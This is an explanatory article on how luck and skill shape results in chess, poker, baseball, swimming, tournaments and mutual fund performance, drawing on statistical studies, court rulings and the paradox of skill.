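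Sonas attributes the shortfall to ratings that are too stretched out, though he finds less stretching among the strongest players. Shrinking every gap by a third gives a prediction of 87 per cent for the games with the shortfall. It also predicts that the 1900s group would score 96 per cent against players in the 1100s and 97 per cent against those in the 1000s, which matches the actual results. This explanation fits much better than chance does. A coin toss would have to decide 18 per cent of the games to account for the shortfall, and then no player could average more than 91 per cent against anyone. Given the group's 97 per cent score, a coin toss can have decided at most about 6 per cent of these games.

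A chess rating is an estimate from past results, so it can be out of date or distorted by luck. In some upsets, therefore, the lower-rated player is actually the stronger one. Levanzov (2026), in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*, points to juniors who improve faster than their ratings do, especially in countries such as Kazakhstan and Australia, where they rarely meet foreign opponents. When a whole group improves but its members play only each other, their ratings can't all rise.

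Real upsets happen too, because nobody plays equally well every day. In Elo's original model, a player's performance in a game varies around their true strength with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 283 points, so a player who is 200 points weaker outperforms the stronger one in about 24 per cent of games. The weaker player wins fewer games than that, because many end in draws. Berg's formula for draws implies that a player rated 2,400 wins only about 9 per cent of games against opponents rated 2,600 and draws about 30 per cent.

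Mistakes also depend on which positions come up. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined positions with so few pieces left that a computer can work out the best moves exactly. The share of available moves that were blunders predicted errors better than the player's skill or remaining time. Players can't see far enough ahead to know which hard positions they are heading for, so a strong player may meet one in one game and avoid it in a rematch. Levanzov writes that one slightly inaccurate choice in the opening, especially with Black, can also keep a grandmaster from beating a much lower-rated opponent.

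Other upsets would happen again if the same two people replayed the game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used more than a billion online games to study cycles, in which one way of playing beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A single rating per player can't represent a cycle, so the result counts as noise under an Elo or Bradley–Terry model. But an advantage over a particular opponent that lasts from game to game is skill under the definition used for golf, so part of what looks like chance in chess under these models is skill.

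## Poker: how many hands it takes for skill to show

A beginner can beat a professional on any hand of poker, because the shuffle decides which cards each holds, whereas a much stronger chess player rarely loses even one game. Most research concerns no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and can bet all their chips at any point. *United States v. Dicristina* (Weinstein, 2012), a ruling on whether poker is gambling, recounts an extreme case that prosecutors put to an expert witness. A weak player bets everything on a seven and a two, probably the worst starting hand, and a strong player calls with two aces, the best. The weak player still wins about one time in eight, and can then leave with the money.

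### From one hand to a year of play

Players measure their win rate in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, found that online players with the best past records went on to win about 5 or 6 big blinds per 100 hands, before the house fee. Their simulations imply that luck has a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds over 100 hands.

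A player with a win rate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands expects to win 500 big blinds over 10,000 hands. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of hands, so it rises from 85 big blinds over 100 hands to 850 over 10,000. The player finishes behind only if the result is more than 500 big blinds, or 0.59 standard deviations, below what was expected. If results follow a bell curve, the player has a 72 per cent chance of being ahead.

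| Hands | Expected winnings | Standard deviation of luck | Chance of being ahead | Same, with a win rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 85 | 52% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 269 | 57% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 850 | 72% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,688 | 97% | 77% |

Playing 100,000 hands at one online table takes most of a working year at 60 to 80 hands an hour. Many regulars play several tables at once and reach that total much sooner.

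The last column shows how much the house's fee, or rake, can reduce winnings. In the high-stakes games that Potter van Loon and colleagues studied, the best tenth of players made 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands before the fee. The fee averaged about 1.8 across all players at those tables, which would leave the best tenth a little over 2. At low stakes the best tenth made 7.4, but the average fee was about 9.4, which would leave them with a loss. Good players probably pay less than average, since they enter fewer pots and can get rebates.

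Even a long record measures a win rate imprecisely. *Playing the Player* (2025), which describes a poker program that adapts to its opponents, gives 50,000 hands as the minimum for any confidence and says games with larger swings can require up to 200,000. Based on the figures above, luck still shifts the measured win rate by about 2 big blinds per 100 hands after 200,000 hands, so a player whose true rate is 5 could easily have a measured rate of 3 or 7.

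The cards alone may account for little of this luck. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, trained a neural network to predict people's profits from the cards in 150,000 two-player hands against DeepStack, a program that can beat professionals. The predictions typically accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance in profit per hand, though a better network might have accounted for more. As Cloud and Laber acknowledge, the rest of the variance isn't skill, because players vary their bets and bluffs at random and the same deal can produce very different pots. Under the definition used for golf, anything that would change if the same people replayed the deal is luck.

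### A year of online records

Potter van Loon and colleagues bought a year of records from one large poker site, covering more than 600,000 accounts and 456 million player-hands (a player-hand is one player's part in one hand). They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then looked at how the same people did in the next six.

Win rate alone was a poor predictor of players' later rank. Of the top tenth, 13.6 per cent stayed there, but 12.3 per cent fell to the bottom tenth, because reckless players and those with short records tend to land at one extreme or the other. The researchers therefore divided each win rate by its standard error, which favours steady winners with long records. On this ranking, 20.7 per cent of the top tenth stayed there and only 5.4 per cent fell to the bottom tenth. If poker were pure chance, both figures would be about 10 per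 cent.

Players who drop out complicate the comparison. Only 20,632 of the 36,570 ranked players appear in the second period. A losing streak can end a player's record by using up their money, while a winning streak is usually followed by more hands that dilute it. Someone with a small budget could therefore do badly in both periods without being a worse player. To address this, the researchers compared each player's first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000, and the results persisted.

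They persisted only weakly, however. Win rates over the first 1,000 hands explained 0.5 per cent of the variance in win rates over the next 1,000. Skill's share of the variance is larger than this, because luck affects both records and so weakens the link twice. If skill accounts for a share S of the variance in each record, one record explains only S² of the variance in the other. The slope of the relationship, which equals S, was 0.066, so a player 10 big blinds above average in the first record was on average 0.66 above in the second. Skill's share over 1,000 hands was therefore about 7 per cent, the square of which is the 0.5 per cent above.

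By the same arithmetic, skill accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of the variance in the results of single hands, and skill and luck contribute equally after about 14,000 hands. In the sports leagues, they contributed equally after 11 games in basketball and 83 in baseball.

If the players had stayed the same, skill's share would have risen to about 41 per cent over 10,000 hands. The measured slope was only 0.152, which implies a share of about 15 per cent. That comparison included only players with at least 20,000 hands in the year, and many losing players quit before then. Those who remained were more alike in skill. For them, skill and luck contribute equally after about 56,000 hands, four times as many as for the wider group in the same game on the same site.

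### The 1,500-hand test

The best-known figure from *Beyond Chance?* is much lower because it comes from comparing the best and worst 1 per cent of players in the first six months. The researchers drew an equal number of hands at random from each group's play in the second six months, checked which group had won more, and repeated this 25,000 times.

They said that skill dominates once the better group is ahead more than 75 per cent of the time. The better player wins 75 per cent of comparisons if skill decides half of them and a coin toss decides the rest. This threshold applies the idea behind Jerdee and Newman's luck parameter to a whole session instead of a single game.

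The best 1 per cent of players needed 1,471 hands, or roughly 19 to 25 hours at one table, to be ahead of the worst 1 per cent three-quarters of the time. The best tenth needed 6,512 hands to do the same against the worst tenth. Requiring the best 1 per cent to be ahead 95 per cent of the time would raise their figure to about 8,700 hands.

The test may overstate how many hands it takes for skill to show when strong and weak players meet directly. The two groups mostly did not play each other, and the strong players' opponents included other strong players. The sample also included few complete beginners.

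### Tournament players

Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. They classed 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled, using only information from before the series, such as magazine rankings, the biggest winners of 2009 and a list of past champions. These players earned a 30.5 per cent return on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6 per cent. The house kept 7.5 per cent of entry fees on average, so about half of the other entrants' loss went to the house rather than to better players.

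Nearly three quarters of the marked players' profit came from one tournament, the Main Event. Its first prize of almost $9 million was more than they made from the event as a group. Excluding the Main Event, their return falls to 9.8 per cent, compared with −13.8 per cent for the others.

The result also depends on who counts as skilled. Players on *Bluff* magazine's list made 36.3 per cent, but past champions lost 14.3 per cent, almost as much as the unmarked entrants. Winning one large tournament takes a lot of luck, and some of the titles may have been many years old. Levitt and Miles argue that, because some players are mislabelled, the gap they found underestimates the role of skill. That is true on average over many series, but in any one year a few large prizes can widen or narrow the gap.

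Finishing order is less sensitive to the size of the prizes. When a marked and an unmarked player entered the same tournament and at least one of them won money, the marked player finished higher 54.9 per cent of the time. Levitt and Miles compare this with baseball, where teams that made the previous season's playoffs won 55.7 per cent of games against teams that didn't. They suggest that if baseball is a game of skill, poker is too. But they are comparing a whole poker tournament with a single baseball game, whose result is mostly luck.

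Croson, Fishman and Pope (2008), in *Poker Superstars*, tested whether earlier top-18 finishes predicted a player's place among the last 18 in 81 large poker tournaments and 48 professional golf tournaments. They used only the last 18 poker players because they had no lists of entrants. Poker players who had reached the last 18 before finished 0.78 places higher than those who had not, compared with 1.42 places in golf. Each additional earlier appearance predicted a finish about 0.22 places higher in both games. Neither difference between the games was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that top poker players differ in skill about as much as top golfers. The first pair of estimates is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, since the two do not differ significantly even though the golf figure is nearly double the poker one.

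Among the top 18 finishers, past results explained at most 2.8 per cent of the variance in finishing order in poker and 1.6 per cent in golf. Skill accounts for about 55 per cent of the variance in golfers' scores over a four-round major, but looking only at the top 18 hides most of that, because everyone who gets that far has played well that week, and some of the weaker ones were lucky. Levitt and Miles point out that a taste for risk can also look like skill in records that include only survivors, because poker players who take big risks to win go out early more often but have more chips when they survive.

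### Whether skill "predominates"

These studies attracted attention partly because American gambling law often depends on the balance of skill and chance. *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (Burke, 2020), an Illinois Supreme Court ruling on fantasy sports, describes three tests. Most courts ask whether skill or chance predominates. Others call a contest gambling if chance materially affects the outcome, even when skill matters more, and a few call it gambling if it involves any chance at all.

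In the *Dicristina* case, the defence had to show that skill predominates in poker. Its expert, the economist Randal Heeb, used 415 million online hands and scored players on 240 statistics about how they played. After about 900 hands, a player from the more skilled half was ahead of one from the less skilled half 90 per cent of the time. Potter van Loon and colleagues object that Heeb measured playing style and winnings over the same hands. Players who happen to get good cards bet more aggressively and also win more, so some luck gets counted as skill. If luck was as large in Heeb's data as in theirs, his result would require the two halves' win rates to differ by about 50 big blinds per 100 hands. In their data, the best and worst 1 per cent of players differed by 21.

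Duersch and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from 194,032 two-player online tournaments. They classify poker as mainly a game of chance because poker ratings were spread about as narrowly as chess ratings would be if coin tosses decided three quarters of the games. However, they count each short tournament as a single game, and half the players entered only one, so those players' ratings had almost no time to separate.

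*Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) applied the same method to different formats. Cutting the starting chips from 1,500 to 500 and shortening the time for decisions reduced the top players' chance of beating the bottom ones from 67 to 54 per cent.

| Who is compared | Required chance of being ahead | Play needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better half and worse half (Heeb) | 90% | about 900 hands |
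| Best and worst 1% (Potter van Loon and colleagues) | 75% | 1,471 hands |
| Best and worst tenth (Potter van Loon and colleagues) | 75% | 6,512 hands |
| All players, one standard deviation apart (Duersch and colleagues) | 75% | 1,405 tournaments |
| Players with 100 or more tournaments, one standard deviation apart (Duersch and colleagues) | 75% | 59 tournaments |
| Best and worst 1%, normal speed (Lambrecht) | 75% | 5 tournaments |
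| Best and worst 1%, fast version (Lambrecht) | 75% | 59 tournaments |

No one can therefore say whether skill predominates in poker without first specifying the amount of play, the players to compare and how reliably the better one must win. Potter van Loon and colleagues know of no legislature that has specified these. The dissenting judge in *Dew-Becker* rejected judging skill over many rounds. He argued that statistics of this kind show at most that skill matters over a whole series of bets, and warned that relying on them would make poker legal in Illinois.

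The prosecution's expert in *Dicristina* thought the defence had asked the wrong question, because people play poker to make money, not just to lose less than someone else. In Heeb's own data, only players somewhere above the 90th percentile of skill made a profit. Weinstein nevertheless ruled that skill predominates and threw out the conviction. The ABA Journal's *Is poker more a game of skill?* reports that an appeals court later reinstated it, holding that the poker club was illegal under federal law even if skill predominates.

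## Why luck decides more when competitors become equally good

When competitors improve, they often also become more alike in skill, so luck accounts for a larger share of who wins even though everyone plays better. Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. Among online poker players who lasted at least 20,000 hands, luck explained more of the differences in results than it did in the group they started in, although they were a stronger group.

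The paradox follows from the variance formula, which does not include the average level of skill. In the hypothetical contests below, each unit of skill adds one unit to the result, and luck always has a standard deviation of 10.

| Period | Average skill | Standard deviation of skill | Luck's share of variance | Better of two random competitors wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20% | 85% |
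| Everyone improves equally | 150 | 20 | 20% | 85% |
| Weaker competitors catch up | 150 | 10 | 50% | 75% |
| Almost everyone is equal | 180 | 5 | 80% | 65% |

When everyone improves by the same amount, luck's share stays the same. It rises only if the differences in skill shrink and luck does not shrink with them. The same arithmetic applies to psychological tests. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that a test ranks people who are much alike, such as university students, less reliably than a mixed group, even if its measurement error is the same. Whether competitors become more alike as they improve is a separate question, for which baseball is the best-known case.

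### The disappearance of the .400 hitter

A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official attempts, called at bats, so a .400 hitter gets a hit in four of every ten. In the American and National Leagues, somebody hit .400 in nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930. The last player to do it was Ted Williams, who hit .406 in 1941.

In *Losing the Edge*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that baseball's average hitter hardly changed as .400 seasons disappeared. The American League as a whole hit .259 in 1911–1920 and .257 in 1951–1960. But somebody passed .400 in three seasons of the first decade, while the best average in the second was .388. The steady league average counts against the fans' usual explanations, which were that the old hitters were better or that pitching, fielding and travel had made hitting harder.

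Gould suspected that the extremes had moved because the whole range had narrowed. For each league and year, he compared the league batting average with the five highest and five lowest averages among regular players. The top five were 91 points (thousandths) above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 from 1901 to 1930, and 69 over the next five decades. The bottom five also moved towards the average, from 71 points below it in the earliest decade to about 35 points below it in the middle of the twentieth century. Better pitching alone would have lowered the worst hitters' averages too.

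He also expected the pattern to break in the 1960s, when the leagues grew from eight teams each to twelve and had to hire weaker players. Only the low averages changed, falling back to more than 40 points below the league average in the 1970s. The gap between the top averages and the league average stayed the same. This probably means the narrowing continued at the top, since the five best hitters in a twelve-team league are a more select group than the five best in an eight-team league.

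Gould later measured the standard deviation of all regular players' batting averages, and Baseball Prospectus' *Schrodinger's Bat The Myth of the Golden Age* extended his figures to 2006. An average of .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. If averages follow a bell curve, about one regular player in 290 would reach .400 in the 1920s and one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

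Part of the change came from a lower mean. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) gives league averages of .288 for the 1920s and .266 for the 1990s. With the distances above, these averages imply that the standard deviation fell from about 41 points to 34. If only the mean had fallen, .400 would have been 3.2 standard deviations above it, a level that about one player in 1,600 would reach. The narrower spread therefore explains more of the change than the lower mean does.

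These figures also give a rough estimate of luck. Over 500 at bats, chance gives a typical hitter's average a standard deviation of about 20 points. Chance therefore accounts for 24 per cent of the variance in the 1920s and 35 per cent in the 1990s. Both shares should be somewhat higher, because regulars hit better than the league average. Their mean is closer to .400, which makes the implied spread smaller. Williams's season was four standard deviations above the mean. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), Mauboussin calculates that a hitter four standard deviations above the mean in 2011 would have hit .380.

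None of this shows that players improved, because a batting average also depends on the pitchers, and the leagues adjust the rules to keep the two sides balanced. After the American League's average dropped to .230 in 1968, baseball lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone. Baseball Prospectus tries to use pitchers' batting as a fixed yardstick, because teams hire pitchers for their pitching. Pitchers have hit worse and worse relative to everyone else since 1871, except during the Second World War, when minor-league players filled in for absent regulars. This is consistent with other hitters improving, although pitchers may also have practised batting less.

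### Swimming times

Race times avoid this problem because they show both how fast people are and how far apart they finish. *Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* (Anameriç, Cengizel and colleagues, 2026) covers the times of Olympic finalists from 1924 to 2024. In the men's 1,500 metres, the average time fell from 1,280 seconds to 881. The standard deviation fell from 53.6 seconds to 6.6, or from 4.2 per cent of the average time to 0.7.

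Their figures for the men's 100 metres freestyle fit the paradox less well. The standard deviation dropped from 1.49 seconds in 1924 to 0.48 in 1932, but it was still 0.50 in 2024, even though the average finalist had become 11 seconds faster. A final has too few swimmers to measure the spread precisely, but these finals did not become obviously closer over those ninety years.

Other results also suggest that convergence is common in maturing sports but not universal. *Prediction and Analysis of Tokyo Olympic Games Swimming Results* (Demarie, Chirico and Galvani, 2022) found that the gap between the winner and the last finalist in four shorter events shrank from 5.2 seconds in 1968 to 1.7 in 2016, then widened to 2.5 at the Tokyo Games. In the men's Olympic marathon, the gap between first and twentieth place fell from 40 minutes in 1932 to 9 in 2008. But *Analysis of 10 km swimming performance*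 found no significant change in the gap between first and tenth place across 47 open-water races.

### Why competitors converge

Gould's explanation was that everyone learned the best methods. Willie Keeler could hit .432 in 1897 by placing the ball away from fielders who had not yet worked out where to stand. Miceli instead emphasises better screening of players. Suppose players' abilities range evenly from 50 to 150, so the best player is 1.5 times as good as the average. If better scouting keeps out everyone below 90, the average rises to 120 and the best player is only 1.25 times as good. He hits less well against this stronger league, though he is no worse a player. Luck decides more in both accounts, but in Miceli's the best players need not be better than their predecessors.

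A wider search for talent can have the same effect. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin credits worldwide recruiting as well as better training and coaching. He considers basketball an exception, and Valuentum's *The Skill Paradox Myth Investing* reports that he attributes this to the large differences among very tall players.

Some kinds of convergence have little to do with anyone's skill. Drafts even out teams rather than players, so Palmer's finding that baseball teams became more evenly matched is weak evidence about individuals. Drafts cannot explain Gould's result, which compares individual hitters. Better pools and swimsuits help explain faster swimming times, since the biggest improvements came in years such as 1972 and 2008, when the facilities, rules or equipment changed. But equipment that everyone uses does not by itself bring swimmers' times closer together.

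Longer seasons also narrow the range of batting averages, because luck averages out over more at bats. Teams in the 1870s played only 65 to 85 games, which gave a player 300 or so at bats. Over that many, luck would have had a standard deviation of about 25 points, instead of 20 over a longer season. Some of the early narrowing Gould found therefore came from a drop in the effect of luck, which lowers luck's share. Gould warned readers about the short seasons, and most of his case rests on the twentieth century, when schedules were much longer.

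Baseball's Triple Crowns fit this explanation for hitters but not for pitchers. A hitter wins the Triple Crown by leading his league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns*, counts nine winners in the 34 seasons before 1967 and only one since. Narrower differences in skill would make it harder for one player to lead in all three. But seven pitchers won the equivalent award before 1967 and ten won it afterwards. Andres suggests that pitchers get more help from teammates, which may be true but does not explain why their award did not become rarer.

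### Able and lucky winners

In a large field, even a small amount of luck can decide who comes first. The economist Robert Frank simulated contests in which skill made up 98 per cent of each contestant's score and luck 2 per cent. Financial Advisor's *Why Luck Plays a Big Role in Making You Rich* reports that the most skilled contestant won 22 per cent of the time against a field of 1,000 and 6 per cent against a field of 100,000.

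Suppose that skill scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Skill counts for 98% of a contestant's total, and luck can add up to 2 points. In a field of 1,000, about 20 people are close enough to the top for luck to lift them into first place, and in a field of 100,000 there are about 2,000. The most skilled person is unlikely to be luckier than all of them, and so usually loses. But the winner is always nearly as skilled, because a contestant with a skill score of 97 and perfect luck would total only 97.1 points, while the most skilled of the 1,000 would have about 97.9 with no luck at all.

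The effect is weaker when few people are near the top. A simulation in Significance picked 450 professors from 100,000 doctoral students whose merit followed a bell curve, with luck given a weight of 5 per cent. The professors' average merit score was 92, compared with 75 for all students, and their average luck score was 69, compared with an average of 50.

Each round of a knockout contest narrows the differences in talent among the remaining competitors. In *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions*, Sobkowicz, Frank and colleagues (2019) simulated a million runners in heats of ten, where only the winner of each heat advanced. Each runner had a fixed talent between 0 and 1 and drew new luck in every round. Even with talent and luck weighted equally, practically nobody with a talent below 0.5 won a third-round heat. By the fifth round the cut-off was about 0.8. The remaining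 runners were all very talented, and the eventual winner nearly always had better than average luck in almost every round.

They then fitted the model to Olympic 100-metre results since 1968, which gave luck a weight of 4 per cent in a runner's score for men and 6 per cent for women. With the men's weight, luck accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of the variance in scores across the million runners, but it would account for nearly 60 per cent among the finalists if their talents had a standard deviation of 0.01.

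The weight given to luck looks too high for women. The model implies that a woman's performance in consecutive races should differ by about 2.4 per cent of the world-record standard, but the real difference was about 1.3 per cent. For men, the model implies 1.6 per cent and the real difference was 1.2 per cent. Matching the real variation would require a weight on luck of about 3 per cent for both sexes. That is still enough to matter in a final. At the 2016 Olympics, about 1 per cent separated Usain Bolt from the man in fourth place, roughly the gap that luck would produce between two equally fast runners.

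### When the most successful are not the most skilled

In Frank's contest, a better result is still a sign of more skill. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, the people with the very best results are less skilled, on average, than those just below them. Success in this model makes further success more likely, much more so for some competitors than for others. Denrell explains that an extreme record is therefore mainly a sign of a strong rich-get-richer effect.

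A simpler model in *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows what kind of luck this requires. Half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. Each firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which is drawn once and never changes. The table shows the chance that a firm with a given performance has a skill of 1, for two kinds of luck.

| Performance | Luck follows a bell curve | Luck has heavy tails |
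|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

On a bell curve, each extra unit of luck is much rarer than the last, so a high result is strong evidence that skill supplied one of the units. With heavy tails (here a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom), luck of 100 is almost as common as luck of 99, so an enormous success is almost no evidence of skill. When Denrell and colleagues repeatedly replaced the worst tenth of firms in their model, the skilled share of the population first rose and then fell back towards half. The share did not fall back if firms drew new luck in every period, even with heavy tails. The result therefore applies better to a business built on one early break than to a sprinter who must win every round.

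Pop music may be a real example. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a study of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act had reached the top 20, its next single reached only 40th to 45th place on average. The acts predicted to do best with their next single were those that had peaked between 22nd and 30th. A follow-up's chart position is an imperfect measure of talent, since a novelty hit can sell well without creating demand for a second one. Liu and Tsay also cite the plateau in Swedish earnings, but the Finnish and Norwegian records do not show it.

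People find it hard to take this into account. In an experiment described by the University of Warwick, 58 per cent of participants assumed the most successful performers were the most skilled, despite clear feedback and a reward for accuracy.

### A newcomer from outside the field

As competitors become nearly equal in skill, luck explains a larger share of the variation in their results because their skill varies less. This effect, called the paradox of skill, does not by itself reduce the expected lead of a much better newcomer.

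A given lead can become more decisive as competitors become closer in skill. In the men's 1,500-metre swimming final of 1924, a swimmer 53.6 seconds faster than the average finalist would have been one standard deviation ahead, and if times followed a bell curve, about one finalist in six would have been faster still. In 2024 the same lead would have been eight standard deviations, which would have put the swimmer far ahead of every other finalist.

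Race times show how much a swimmer would gain by going a second faster, but batting averages don show how well a hitter far better than any in the league would do. Beyond that level, extra skill might help less and less. Gould thought that players were approaching a "right wall", a limit on what human bone and muscle can do. Such a limit would make the best human players similar in skill whether or not the game left room for a better one.

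## Investing: telling skilled fund managers from lucky ones

An investment fund's return depends mostly on the whole market, unlike a swimmer's time, which depends mostly on the swimmer. In a good year, a manager can beat the market just by borrowing to invest more or by buying riskier shares. Cochrane and Moskowitz note in *Luck versus Skill* that this takes no special information, because investors can borrow and buy a market index themselves.

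Researchers therefore compare each fund with a mix of passive investments that carries the same risks. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, fit this equation to each fund's monthly returns:

fund return − safe return = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + noise

Here "market" is the stock market's return above that of Treasury bills, "size" is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and "value" is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts minus the return on expensive ones. The coefficients b, s and h measure how closely the fund follows these three returns. The fund's alpha, α, is the average return left over. A fund with an alpha of 2 per cent a year earned 2 percentage points a year more than a passive mix with the same exposures. Many studies add a fourth term for momentum, the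 tendency of recently rising shares to keep rising.

A fund's measured alpha reflects luck as well as skill. Cochrane explains how to estimate the luck from how much returns vary over time, as with golf scores. Fama and French's main sample has 3,156 American stock funds with an average record of 112 months, and the average standard error of their alphas is about 3.4 per cent a year. If every fund had a true alpha of zero and a standard error of that size, luck alone would still give about 32 of them measured alphas above 7.9 per cent a year.

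### An industry with no skill

Fama and French used real returns to simulate an industry in which every fund's true alpha is zero. They measured each fund's alpha between January 1984 and September 2006 and subtracted it from every month of the fund's returns. The adjusted returns vary as the real ones did, but their alpha is exactly zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, so some months came up several times and others not at all, and measured every fund's alpha again. Any alpha they found in this sample was due to luck. They repeated this resampling, called a bootstrap, 10,000 times.

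Each draw used the same months for all funds, because funds own many of the same shares and so tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Separate draws for each fund would lose this correlation. The table compares t-statistics, which are alphas divided by their standard errors, because a short or volatile record can easily produce a large alpha by chance.

| Position among funds | All true alphas zero (simulated) | Real funds after costs | Real funds before fees and expenses |
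|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Fama and French compared real funds' returns after costs with simulations in which every manager had just enough skill to cover those costs. The real funds did worse at almost every level. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year, but the 90th percentile was higher in about nine out of ten simulations. Only the top 2 or 3 per cent of funds did as well as simulated funds of the same rank. Fama and French's best estimate of the true alpha of those top funds is about zero, which is also what a cheap index fund offers.

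The actual t-statistics before fees and expenses are more spread out at both ends than luck alone would make them. Some managers therefore add to returns and others reduce them. These effects roughly cancel out across the industry. The funds together, weighted by size, had an alpha close to zero before expenses and between −0.8 and −1.0 per cent a year after them.

To estimate how much managers differ, Fama and French ran the simulation again with true alphas drawn from a bell curve. A standard deviation of about 1.25 per cent a year came closest to the real results, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.75. Skill's share of the variance in measured alphas is then

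1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 12 per cent

or between 5 and 21 per cent over the plausible range. At this rate, skill and luck would contribute equally after nearly 70 years of monthly returns. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, reports an estimate by Cornell that about 92 per cent of the variation in annual fund performance is noise. Fama and French's figures imply an even higher share for a single year, nearly 99 per cent.

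The 12 per cent also shows how far to discount a good record. If a fund with an average standard error has beaten its benchmark by 5 per cent a year before expenses, the best estimate of its true alpha is only 0.6 per cent. The average fund's expenses were about 1.3 per cent a year, so the fund would need a measured alpha of about 11 per cent for its estimated true alpha to cover them.

### Counting the skilled funds

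*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many funds have a true alpha above, below or equal to zero. It starts with each fund's p-value, the chance that a fund with a true alpha of zero would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. Among zero-alpha funds, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Funds with large positive or negative alphas should have p-values close to 0.

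Nearly all funds with p-values above, say, 0.6 should therefore have zero alpha. That range covers 40 per cent of the scale, so if it contains 30 per cent of all funds, the share of zero-alpha funds is 30/0.4, or 75 per cent.

The next step is to remove the lucky funds from the apparent winners. Suppose 5.6 per cent of all funds pass a test that a zero-alpha fund has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The lucky funds are 5 per cent of the 75 per cent with zero alpha, or 3.75 per cent of all funds. That leaves 1.85 per cent of all funds as skilled. The lucky funds are the "false discoveries" of the title.

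Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American stock funds from 1975 to 2006. After costs, they classed 75.4 per cent as zero-alpha, 24.0 per cent as unskilled and 0.6 per cent as skilled. The skilled share was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though it had been 14.4 per cent in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6 per cent of funds had positive alphas, so most of the skilled managers worked for funds whose charges used up all their gains.

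Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, object that the method lacks statistical power, meaning that it often misses real alphas. It works only if funds with non-zero alphas have p-values near 0. But a true alpha of 2 per cent is small compared with the average standard error of 3.4 per cent in Fama and French's sample, so a fund with that alpha could have almost any p-value. Many of these funds have p-values above the 0.6 line, so the method counts them as having zero alpha.

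In simulations based on real fund data, the method misclassified 65 per cent of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent, and 90 per cent of those with alphas of plus or minus 1 per cent. Barras and colleagues' earlier simulations used larger non-zero alphas, of −3.2 and 3.8 per cent, and 384 months of data per fund, whereas real funds average about 150 months. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare adding more funds to weighing more people on a faulty scale. It does not help, and even 200 years of returns might not be enough.

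The original results also contradict each other. Expenses average about 1 per cent a year, so a fund with zero alpha after expenses must have a positive alpha before them. If 75 per cent of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least that many should have positive alpha before expenses, but the method found only 9.6 per cent. The 75 per cent is therefore better understood as the share of funds whose records are too noisy to classify. The industry's poor overall results do not depend on this method, because averaging over all funds removes most of the luck.

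### Why two bootstraps disagreed

In 2006, four years before Fama and French, Kosowski and colleagues used a bootstrap and found many skilled managers. They resampled each fund separately and included only funds with at least 60 months of returns. In more than 99 per cent of their simulations, the simulated fund at the 95th percentile did worse than the real fund at that percentile. Fama and French repeated the test on the same years with the same rule for choosing funds, but drew the same months for every fund, and the figure fell to 82 per cent. With their own rule, which admits funds with as few as eight months of returns, it fell to 68 per cent.

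Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds whose true alphas they had set. When no fund had any skill, Kosowski and colleagues' method should have given a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The actual rate was between 8.5 and 23.2 per cent, depending on which part of the ranking they tested.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault. Harvey and Liu tested it on five years of data for 186 funds, making 5 per cent of them highly skilled, and the method still missed them at least 85 per cent of the time. A random draw of months may include only a few in which a fund with a short record existed, and so few months can produce an enormous t-statistic by chance. This makes luck look more powerful than it is, so skilled funds no longer stand out. Fama and French used far more funds than this test did, but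 the same fault could have made their estimate of the spread in skill too low.

Harvey and Liu suggest leaving out the short records or the implausible t-statistics. With either correction, the evidence for skilled funds is stronger than Fama and French found but weaker than Kosowski and colleagues found.

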